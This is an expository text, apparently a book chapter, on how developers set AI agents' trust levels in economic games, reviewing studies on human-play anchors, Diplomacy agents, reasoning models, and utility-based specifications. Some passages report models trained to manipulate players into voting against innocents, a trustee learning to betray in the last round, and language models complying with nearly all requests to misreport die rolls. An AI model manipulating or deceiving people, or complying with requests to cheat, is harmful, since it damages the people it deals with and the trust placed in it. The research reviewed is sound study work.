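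The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the payoffs, because λ is measured in units of payoff. If the endowment rises from 10 units to 100 and people still send the same shares, every difference in payoff becomes ten times as large. An agent with λ = 1 then behaves like one with λ = 0.1 in the smaller game and sends nearly everything. To keep the same trust level at both stakes, a designer has to raise λ in proportion or divide the payoffs by the endowment.

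The setting that slightly raises the trustor's level of trust in the example above would almost eliminate the trustee's trustworthiness, because the trustee has much more to gain by departing from human play. Suppose 90% of people return half of 30 units and the rest keep everything, so that keeping earns an extra 15. At λ = 1, the odds of returning fall from 9 to 9 × exp(−15), and the anchored trustee returns the money about three times in a million. Even a return rate of one half would require a λ of about 6.8.

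The anchor also preserves human biases. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, 74% of people trusted a human partner and 62% trusted ChatGPT. Suppose trusting earns 0.5 units on average with either partner, and λ is 0.5. The payoff multiplies the odds of trusting either partner by exp(1), so the agent trusts people 89% of the time and ChatGPT 82%. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7 only because both rates are closer to 100%.

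The same mathematics shows why starting from a clone isn't enough. Under one idealised learning rule, each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(η × *u*(*a*)), where η is a small step size and *u*(*a*) is the action's payoff, and then rescales the probabilities. After *n* updates they are proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(η*n* × *u*(*a*)). This is the anchored policy with λ = 1/(η*n*), so the influence of human play weakens with every update. With a step size of 0.01, the trustor in the example sends 6.8 units after 100 updates and practically everything after 1,000. Real training is noisier, and in self-play the payoffs change too, but a clone used only as a starting point should usually only delay the shift to payoff-driven play.

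### The anchor in Diplomacy

Researchers tested the anchor to human play most thoroughly in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. Players often need each other's help, since a unit can support another power's attack or defence, but only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to judge from moves alone who will help or betray them. Supporting another power resembles sending money in a trust game, though no single number in Diplomacy measures the level of trust.

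In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games. They then trained a copy through self-play, with rewards for gaining centres and for the final result. Both versions beat the older rule-based programs. However, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the self-play stage led to "a breakdown in cooperation". The self-play agent also did worse than the imitation-only network among agents that imitated people, although it did better among agents like itself.

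Jacob and colleagues introduced the anchor as a way to choose moves during play, without retraining the network. Before each move, their program searched for a good response to what the other players might do and penalised moves to which a clone of human players gave low probability. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the clone did, and its score against six copies of the clone was 1.4 times the clone's own. With a much weaker anchor (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than the same search without an anchor and also predicted human moves better.

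Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then used the anchor during self-play training. Two agents trained without the anchor, one starting from random play and the other from a human clone, moved away from human play as training went on. One version of their anchored agent, Diplodocus, greatly improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

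Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans. The two versions ranked first and third by rating among the 43 participants with at least five games, while the unanchored agent that had started from random play ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which player was which, and all three named a Diplodocus agent as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

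Diplodocus used different values of λ to predict play and to choose its own moves. Its predictions allowed for a mixture of player types, from λ = 0.1 for those who stay close to human habits to λ = 0.0001 for those who almost ignore them. It chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001, except in the first turn. It therefore expected human behaviour from others without being bound by it. A trustor built this way would predict how much a human trustee would return and then send everything or nothing, and a trustee would keep whatever it could safely keep. The experts may have preferred Diplodocus for its skill at coordinating as much as for any goodwill, and three opinions are too few to separate the two.

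Later training of language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is similar to the human anchor but weaker. Piche and colleagues used one in two of their three games, with a weight of 0.001. They also divided the points by 100, so the weight corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1 points. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking a cooperative partner for all the coins. At that λ, the gain multiplies the odds of asking for them by exp(50), or more than 10²¹. A penalty this small may keep the model's language intact, but it can't preserve cooperation. The experiments don't show what a penalty a hundred times as large would have done.

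### Models trained to reason

Developers also train language models on rewards that have nothing to do with other players. Reasoning models, for example, learn to write long chains of thought by earning rewards for correct answers to math and programming problems. It isn't obvious how this training should affect the trust they learned from human text.

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) tested several such models as the trustor in a ten-round trust game. The trustor had $10 each round, and a program returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money every time. The prompt gave the number of rounds left and the average return so far. It also told the model to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk.

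The study reports earnings as a share of the most the model could have earned. We can convert these earnings into trust levels because each dollar sent changes the total by a fixed amount. For example, if the trustee returns half of what it receives, a trustor who sends everything earns $150 over the game and one who sends nothing earns $100. When told to maximise profit, DeepSeek-R1 earned 90% of the maximum, or $135, so it must have sent about 70% of its money.

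| Model | Told to maximise profit, half comes back | Told to be helpful, half comes back | Told to seek risk, nothing comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| o1-mini | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o-mini is the only one of these models that isn't a reasoning model. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, sent practically nothing when told to maximise profit, even though the trustee program would have given them a 50% profit. When the program returned all of the tripled money, o1-mini still sent nothing.

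In a transcript that Li and colleagues quote, o1-mini treated the game as a single round against a selfish partner and concluded that it should send nothing. It sent nothing, so it couldn't find out whether the trustee would have repaid it. DeepSeek-R1 first reached the same conclusion but then considered sending a small amount as a test. In both cases, the written reasoning is at least consistent with the amounts sent.

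The researchers describe this as a collapse of trust in the newer GPT models, but the table suggests that o3-mini's training left it with a tendency to follow the stated objective to an extreme, more than with a low level of trust. With the same trustee, o3-mini sent 94% of its money when told to be helpful, more than any other model in the table. When told to seek risk, it sent everything to a trustee who never returned anything. DeepSeek-R1 had also learned to reason from rewards, and it trusted more than GPT-4o-mini under the profit instruction, so such training doesn't always reduce trust.

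Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a more consistent effect on generosity. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six economic games, none of them a trust game. In one, the public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 games, and its reasoning version in 2.

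The drop can also occur without reward training. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, with no change to the model. GPT-4o generated the steps, and they may have pushed it in that direction, since one set the paper describes ended with a step to "ensure self-interest". Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 93 games with extended reasoning and 99 without it, so the effect of thinking longer varies greatly between models. In the trust game, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan found no clear change when they asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step.

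Less generosity doesn't necessarily mean less trust. A player who contributes $1 to the public goods pot gets back 50 cents, so a selfish player should always keep the money. Sending money in a trust game, however, can be profitable. DeepSeek-R1 contributed in none of Li and Shirado's 100 public goods games, but it sent most of its money to the trustee who returned half. A model that reasons about its own profit would do both. But the two studies used different prompts, and R1 gave away 28% of its money in the dictator game, which a purely selfish player wouldn't do.

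Reasoning may also change how much others cooperate. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 together in groups for ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less, but GPT-4o then contributed less too. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. A developer who compared players within a mixed group would have judged o1 the better player.

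These studies can't isolate the effect of reward training. A reasoning model and the ordinary model it is compared with may differ in size and training text as well as in rewards, and only the reasoning model reasons at length before it answers. The instruction in the prompt also has a large effect. A developer could separate these causes by testing the same model just before and after reward training, with and without written reasoning, using identical prompts. Adding Cox's gift game would show whether the training changed the model's generosity or its expectations. The models in both studies are also old, so little can be inferred about current models from their exact levels of trust.

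### Rewards for reading and steering other players

Reward training that involves other players can teach an agent skills that matter for trust without setting its level of trust. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team and the others must identify them.

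Training on wins and losses alone gave unstable results. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and ended near 0.38. A win depends on many players' statements and votes, so it gives little information about which statements or votes helped. The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by identifying one particular player. A model that always played this role improved steadily with the same kind of training. A trust game is more like the Assassin's task, since the amount sent directly affects the payoff. Payoff training should therefore change a trust level more easily than it changes general social skill.

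The researchers got better results when they rewarded specific skills. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out who belonged to which team, its accuracy in Avalon rose from 55% early in training to about 78%. A trustor could use a similar skill to recognise which trustees will repay. In another task, the model played an ally of the werewolf and was rewarded for getting the other players to vote against someone innocent. All five models tested improved, though some only slightly. That skill is closer to what MAX learned as a trustee, because it means leading others into a decision that harms them.

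Training on both skills together raised the win rate in six-player Werewolf from about 25% to almost 100%. In blind ratings of complete games, the trained players scored much higher for strategy. Their score for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00 out of 5, but the increase was not statistically significant. The paper says invited people gave these ratings, though one of its checks implies that a language model may have given some of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence alone could teach agents to manipulate effectively, and suggest also rewarding accurate beliefs and outcomes that benefit the group. Even with these rewards, the designer would still have to decide how much the agent should risk on a partner whose intentions it has judged correctly only 78% of the time.

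## Setting the trust level by specification

A developer can write down a level of trust instead of having the agent learn it from people or from payoffs. The human anchor also includes a number the developer sets, λ, but λ only controls how far the agent may move away from recorded human play. With a *specified target*, the developer describes the disposition itself. Other people can then read the target, argue about it and change it, which is much harder with a habit stored in a network's weights. How far the target settles the agent's level of trust depends on what the developer has written.

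### Four kinds of target

Suppose the developer wants a trustor that sends strangers about half of its endowment.

The most direct way to set an agent's level of trust is to write an amount or a rule, such as "send 5 of 10 units". The rule fixes the agent's actions, so it has nothing to learn. But the developer has to anticipate every situation, and a rule written for 10 units may work poorly for 10,000.

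A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, usually based on how much money each player ends up with, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility. The function determines which outcomes the agent prefers, but the amount it sends also depends on its forecast of what the trustee will return. If two trustors have the same utility function but different forecasts, one could send everything and the other nothing.

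A developer can give a language model an instruction such as "trust strangers moderately". The instruction sets only part of the model's input, and the model's earlier training determines how many dollars "moderately" means. Only a few of the models that Xie and colleagues tested followed such instructions both when told to trust more and when told to trust less.

The developer can also write a utility function, have a program calculate the best action in many games, and train a model on those actions. This is behaviour cloning, except that the examples come from a formula instead of people. The developer controls the training examples completely, but can't be sure what the model will do in a game that the examples don't cover.

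### A trustee that dislikes being ahead

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, it is

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

Here "own" is the player's money and "other" is the partner's. α is the penalty for each unit the player is behind, and β the penalty for each unit the player is ahead. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) call α envy and β guilt in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

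In a single-round example, the trustor has 10 units, the trustee has nothing, and the experimenter triples what the trustor sends. Each unit the trustee returns lowers its payoff by one and narrows its lead by two, because the trustor gains one. Returning a unit therefore changes the trustee's utility by 2β − 1, which is positive only if β is above one half.

A trustee with a weight above one half keeps returning money until the two are equal. If *s* is the amount sent and *y* the amount returned, this happens when

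10 − *s* + *y* = 3*s* − *y*, or *y* = 2*s* − 5.

The trustee stops returning units once the two players' payoffs are equal, because returning more would put it behind. If the trustor sends less than 2.5 units, the trustee is never ahead and returns nothing. Dezfouli and colleagues' FAIR trustee also aimed for equal payoffs, but over ten rounds.

| Trustor sends | Trustee returns | Each ends with |
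|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |

The trustor ends with 5 + *s*, so it profits only if it sends more than 5 units. A cautious trustor that tests this trustee with 2 or 3 units loses money and might wrongly conclude that the trustee is selfish.

The guilt weight can take any value, but the behaviour it produces changes abruptly. When the trustor sends everything, a trustee with a weight of 0.49 returns nothing, while one with a weight of 0.51 returns 15 of its 30 units. A trustor that cares only about money and knows the weight would therefore send nothing to the first trustee and everything to the second.

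When both players have the same guilt weight and know it, the trustor sends nothing if the weight is below one quarter. Between one quarter and one half, it sends 2.5 units, although it knows that nothing will come back. It starts 10 units ahead and each unit it sends narrows the gap by four, so it gives until the two players are equal. Above one half, it sends all 10 units. As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the trust level therefore jumps from 0 to 0.25 and then to 1, and no weight gives the level of 0.5 that the developer wanted.

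Randomness in the agent's choices smooths the jumps. Economists often assume that a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(U/λ), which has the same form as the human anchor if the clone treats all actions as equally likely. Suppose the trustee holds 30 units and can return either 15 or nothing. At λ = 1, it returns 15 units 43% of the time with a guilt weight of 0.49, and 57% of the time with a weight of 0.51. At λ = 0.01, it almost never returns them with the lower weight and almost always does with the higher one. The developer therefore has to choose λ, which sets the amount of randomness, as well as the weight.

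### The same weight under other rules

One argument for writing a utility function instead of a rule is that the function should still make sense when the game changes. The table compares a trustee whose guilt weight is above one half with one that follows the rule "return half". In each game, the trustor has sent all 10 of its units.

| Trustee starts with | Multiplier | Guilt weight above ½: returns | Trustor's profit | "Return half": returns | Trustor's profit |
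|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 of 30 | 5 | 15 of 30 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 of 30 | 10 | 15 of 30 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 of 20 | 5 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

The two trustees behave identically in half of these games, so a developer who tested only those games would see no difference. When the trustee starts with money of its own, the rule keeps the returned share constant, while the utility function keeps the players' final holdings equal. Neither guarantees the trustor a profit when the experimenter only doubles the money. A developer who wants trustors never to lose money by trusting would have to specify that instead, for example with a rule to return at least what the trustor sent.

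Outside the laboratory, it isn't obvious what the utility function should count as a player's money. An agent trading for a small shop with a large supplier could count only the gains from the current deal, or everything the two businesses own. With the same guilt weight, it might share the gains in the first case and keep them all in the second.

### Reading the number off human play

The developer still needs a value for the weight. Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, proposed taking it from trust-game experiments. This combines copying and specifying, because people supply the data and the developer reduces that data to a number that anyone can inspect.

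In their game, the trustor can end the game at once, leaving each player with $10, or let the trustee choose. The trustee can then take $25 and leave the trustor $15, or take $40 and leave the trustor nothing. In the experiments they used, 46 of 98 trustors let the trustee choose, and 31 of those 46 trustees honoured that trust by taking $25.

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the trustor's payoff for trusting and another to the trustee's payoff for being trustworthy. They call these bonuses "Kantian values", after the idea that an action can be right in itself. They then assume that people's choices were an equilibrium, with each player indifferent between the two options, and calculate the bonuses that would make this true:

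- Trusting paid $15 about 67% of the time, for an average of about $10. That equals the sure $10, so the trustor's bonus is about $0.
- Being trustworthy costs the trustee $15, but only if the trustor trusts, which happened 47% of the time. The average cost is about $7, so the trustee's bonus is about $7.

Wang and colleagues suggest using these values as parameters for ethical AI. However, the $7 bonus would be too small for a trustee that moves after the trustor, because being trustworthy then costs the full $15. The agent would compare $25 + $7 with $40 and take the $40 every time, although two thirds of the people it was modelled on turned the $40 down.

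The mistake is averaging the cost over games in which the trustee had no decision to make. Correcting the bonus to $15 makes the agent indifferent but gives it no reason to be trustworthy exactly two thirds of the time. A more natural reading of the data is that some people would need far less than $15 to betray someone and others far more. No single bonus can represent both groups, so using one brings back the problem of cloning a mixed population.

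The guilt weight has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.24 from 112 people who played several games. In the worked example above, a trustee with this weight, no other social motive and no randomness would return nothing, but many people do return money. The full estimate also includes a moral weight and a lot of randomness, so a developer who used only the 0.24 would build an agent much less trustworthy than the average person.

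### Adding the partner to a learner's reward

A developer can also use a utility function as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent then learns from experience how its partners behave, so the developer doesn't have to supply a forecast.

Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, did this with a five-round trust game in which the trustor received 10 coins each round. Their agents' reward in each round was

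own coins + *w*ₒ × partner's coins − *w*ᵢ × the difference between the two.

The weight *w*ₒ stands for altruism and *w*ᵢ for dislike of inequality, whether the agent is ahead or behind. "Proself" agents had zero for both weights, while "prosocial" agents had random values between 0 and 0.5. Some agents were deep Q-networks, and others stored past rounds and chose by recalling similar ones, a method closer to some psychological models of memory.

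The agents and 198 people played against programs that became more generous when treated generously and greedier when treated greedily. Each person played thirty games. Afterwards, 115 of the people said they had tried to earn a high score for both players, and the other 83 said they had cared only about their own score.

| | Extra share of coins passed on by prosocial players | Drop in last-round betrayals |
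|---|---|---|
| People | 15 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Deep Q-networks | 8 | 34 |
| Memory-based agents | 3 | 22 |

A last-round betrayal here means the trustee returned less than a fifth of its coins. The added terms moved both kinds of agent in the right direction, but their effect on overall generosity was smaller than in people, and their effect on the last round was larger. The prosocial agents also behaved no more like prosocial people than the proself agents did. Duggins and colleagues therefore have better evidence that these terms change what an agent learns than that the terms reproduce human motives.

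The last round shows why the effect is uneven. When a trustee that is ahead returns one coin, it values the partner's gain at *w*ₒ and the two-coin narrowing of the gap at 2*w*ᵢ. It therefore returns money only if *w*ₒ + 2*w*ᵢ is above 1, the value of the coin it gives up. If the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, only a quarter of the prosocial agents would meet this condition, and the rest would have no reason to return anything in the last round.

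Altruism also affects the two roles differently. Suppose *w*ₒ is 0.4 and *w*ᵢ is zero. As trustor, the agent gives up one coin so that its partner receives three, which it values at 1.2 coins. It therefore sends everything, even to a trustee that never returns anything. As trustee in the last round, it would value each coin it returned at only 0.4 coins, so it keeps everything. The same setting makes the agent completely trusting but completely untrustworthy, which a designer who asked for "moderate altruism" probably did not intend.

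### Training examples calculated from a utility

Lu and colleagues tested whether a language model can acquire a specified utility from examples. They started with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and trained one version to be self-interested and another to be "Kantian". The self-interested utility is simply the player's own expected payoff. The Kantian utility is

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner played the same way.

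The second part represents what would happen if everyone acted this way. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, giving the two parts equal weight.

Each version learned from 400 examples of only one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. For each example, a program picked new payoffs and calculated the best strategy, assuming that partners cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. The model then learned to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. In one example for the self-interested version, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 points and mutual defection 38. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. The calculation goes like this:

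1. A second player who sees cooperation should defect, since 90 is more than 81. After defection it should also defect, since 38 is more than 34.
2. A first player who cooperates expects the partner to cooperate 28% of the time, for an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16.
3. A first player who defects expects cooperation 11% of the time, for an average of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.
4. The best strategy is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

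Most of the examples used payoffs for which the intended utility gives a different answer from other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality. This is sensible, because examples that fit several motives wouldn't show the model which one to learn.

Lu and colleagues then tested the models on new payoffs in the same game, on an ultimatum game, and on a trust game with all-or-nothing choices. In the trust game, both players get 30 points if the trustor doesn't trust. If the trustor trusts and the trustee shares, each gets 50, 60 or 70 points, depending on the version. If the trustee keeps the money, it gets 80 or 90 and the trustor gets 20 or 10. These are the averages over six versions:

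| Player | Trusts | Shares | Expects others to trust | Expects others to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 33% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 95% | 59% | 64% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 55% | 55% | 44% |
| Kantian version | 99% | 88% | 81% | 72% |

The training clearly changed the model, but the self-interested version did not consistently act in its own interest as a trustee. It shared in 55% of cases, more often than people do, although a trustee that cares only about its own points should never share. As second player in the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated. The second player has the same choice in both games, between the middle payoff for both players and the highest payoff for itself with the lowest for its partner. The model had learned what to do in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reliably apply it when the options had different names.

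It also shared more often when keeping paid more. In the versions where keeping paid 90 points, it shared 77% of the time on average, compared with 33% where keeping paid 80. The trustor also lost more from betrayal in the 90-point versions, so the model may still have had some of GPT-4o's concern for its partner. Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to each model's choices and estimated a guilt weight of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for the self-interested version, which should have had a weight of zero.

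Some of the amounts the models risked didn't fit their own forecasts. In one version of the trust game, sharing left each player with 50 points and betrayal left the trustor with 10. The self-interested model predicted that 46% of trustees would share, which makes trusting worth 28.4 points on average. Not trusting was worth 30, but the model trusted every time. The mismatch was much larger in one prisoner's dilemma, where the model always cooperated even though its forecasts made cooperating first worth about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because their careful selection of examples left many games in which cooperating first was the right answer. The model may have learned to give that answer without calculating which choice was worth more.

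The Kantian version has a similar problem. When sharing gives each player 50 points and keeping gives them 90 and 10, a player who takes both roles equally often averages 50 either way. Universal sharing is therefore no better than universal keeping, and self-interest favours keeping, so under the formula the player should keep the money. However, the model always shared. When keeping gives 80 and 20, the formula gives the same result, but the model shared 30% of the time.

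The two versions also behaved differently from each other and from GPT-4o when Lu and colleagues moved beyond these games and had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all of them charged more than the competitive price, with GPT-4o highest and the Kantian version lowest. When it encouraged competition, the Kantian version charged less than the competitive price. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that moral preferences can make a market more competitive. But the formula counts only the firm's own profit, and if both firms charge the same price, that profit is highest at the monopoly price. A firm that followed the formula should therefore charge more than a self-interested one. The model may have learned a general idea of morality that includes concern for customers, rather than the utility function that generated its examples.

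These results come from one model and a deliberately small set of examples, so a larger and more varied set might do better. Even so, training on the examples changed behaviour more clearly than prompting did. When Lu and colleagues instead described the model as self-interested or Kantian in the prompt, it cooperated a lot under both descriptions and didn't respond consistently to the payoffs. They didn't try putting the formula or detailed instructions in the prompt, which might have worked better.

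### How partners respond

Even when an agent follows its specification perfectly, its trust level also depends on how its partners behave. Consider the rule "send everything in round one, then send as much as came back last time, up to 10 units". Over ten rounds of a tripling game, a trustor following this rule has a trust level of 1 with a trustee that returns half of what it receives. With a trustee that returns 30%, each transfer is 10% smaller than the last, and the average level is 0.65. With one that keeps everything, the average is 0.1.

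A rule that always sends 5 units fixes the level of trust, but a trustee that learns from its own payoffs, like MAX, would adapt to it and return nothing. If a developer publishes the specification so that others can check it, an exploiter can also read the rule instead of having to learn it.

People respond to an agent's settings too. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents by self-play in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small room and collect coins in either player's colour. In the basic version, every coin earns its collector one point, but when a player takes a coin in the other player's colour, the other player loses two. The researchers set the target balance between the agent's own reward and its partner's to either selfish or equal, and they made some agents clumsy by replacing half of their chosen actions.

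Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred to play with them. Contrary to expectation, people in the first two studies preferred the less skilled selfish agent to the more skilled one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins.

In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. This is a little like a trustor's decision, since playing with the agent again exposes the player to what it does next. Each extra point of perceived warmth, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted the choice better than players' scores did, explaining about 24% of the variation compared with 10%.

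A prosocial setting can therefore attract more partners to an agent, even if it lowers the agent's earnings from each. Some participants also described feeling guilty about taking points from the kind agents. These remarks count against the worry that people will simply exploit a benevolent machine, although McKee and colleagues report them only as anecdotes. They tested just two values of the prosocial setting, so the study doesn't show whether a moderate value would have been enough.

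### People who write the target

Researchers have studied what people choose when they specify how an agent should act for them. In de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, participants faced social dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. Participants programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they did when they drove themselves. De Melo and colleagues attribute this to people thinking less about short-term gains when they decide in advance.

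Related work supports that explanation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes another study by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. They were just as fair without a machine when they had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Writing a complete plan may therefore matter more than handing it to a machine.

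Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran an experiment with groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the 120-unit target, all its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when they picked a ready-made agent and 7 of 8 when they customised one. The higher success rates with agents fit de Melo's results, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

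The customised agents are more informative. Of 48 participants, 31% wrote an agent that always contributed 2 units, exactly a fair share of the target. Another 41% wrote agents that contributed when the others gave too little, while only 10% wrote agents that rewarded others' contributions by contributing themselves. Making up for what others fail to give is sensible when players risk losing everything. In a trust game, the same rule would mean sending more to a trustee who had just returned too little, so a developer couldn't safely reuse these agents there.

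People sometimes design agents that are more selfish than people usually are in person, as in the negotiation and trading studies that Fernández Domingos and colleagues also review. Designers' views can also change with practice. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had dealt with an artificial negotiator often changed, sometimes dramatically, which tactics they would let their own representative use.

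The form of the specification matters at least as much as its author. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared several forms directly. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others told a machine how to report them, in one of three ways:

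- With rules, they wrote down which number the machine should report for each roll.
- With training data, they picked one of three sets of examples, which were honest, partly dishonest or always reported a six.
- With goals, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. About 75% asked for complete honesty when they wrote rules, 50% when they picked training data and 15% when they set a goal. The results were nearly the same in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague request makes people feel less guilty about cheating, because they don't have to spell out the lie.

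The 15% probably overstates the problem, because any setting below full accuracy counted as a request to cheat, and a person who chose the middle of the dial may only have meant to compromise. The figures are also about honesty, not trust, but the comparison applies quite closely to a trustee. Few people might be willing to write "in the last round, keep everything", but many would set the goal "earn as much as possible", and MAX, trained on that reward, learned to keep everything in the last round.

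When participants gave their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, similar to the share who did so with rules. The machines complied far more readily than the human agents, about half of whom refused requests to cheat fully, even though they were paid to follow instructions. The working paper *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

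Those are all old models, but the attempts to restrain them suggest how a developer might word an instruction about trust. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair had less effect than a sentence that forbade misreporting the die roll, and this explicit ban worked best at the end of the user's message. If the same holds for trustees, "return at least half, including in the last round" should work better than "be trustworthy". An instruction that specific is close to a rule, and it would need rewriting for a game with a different multiplier.
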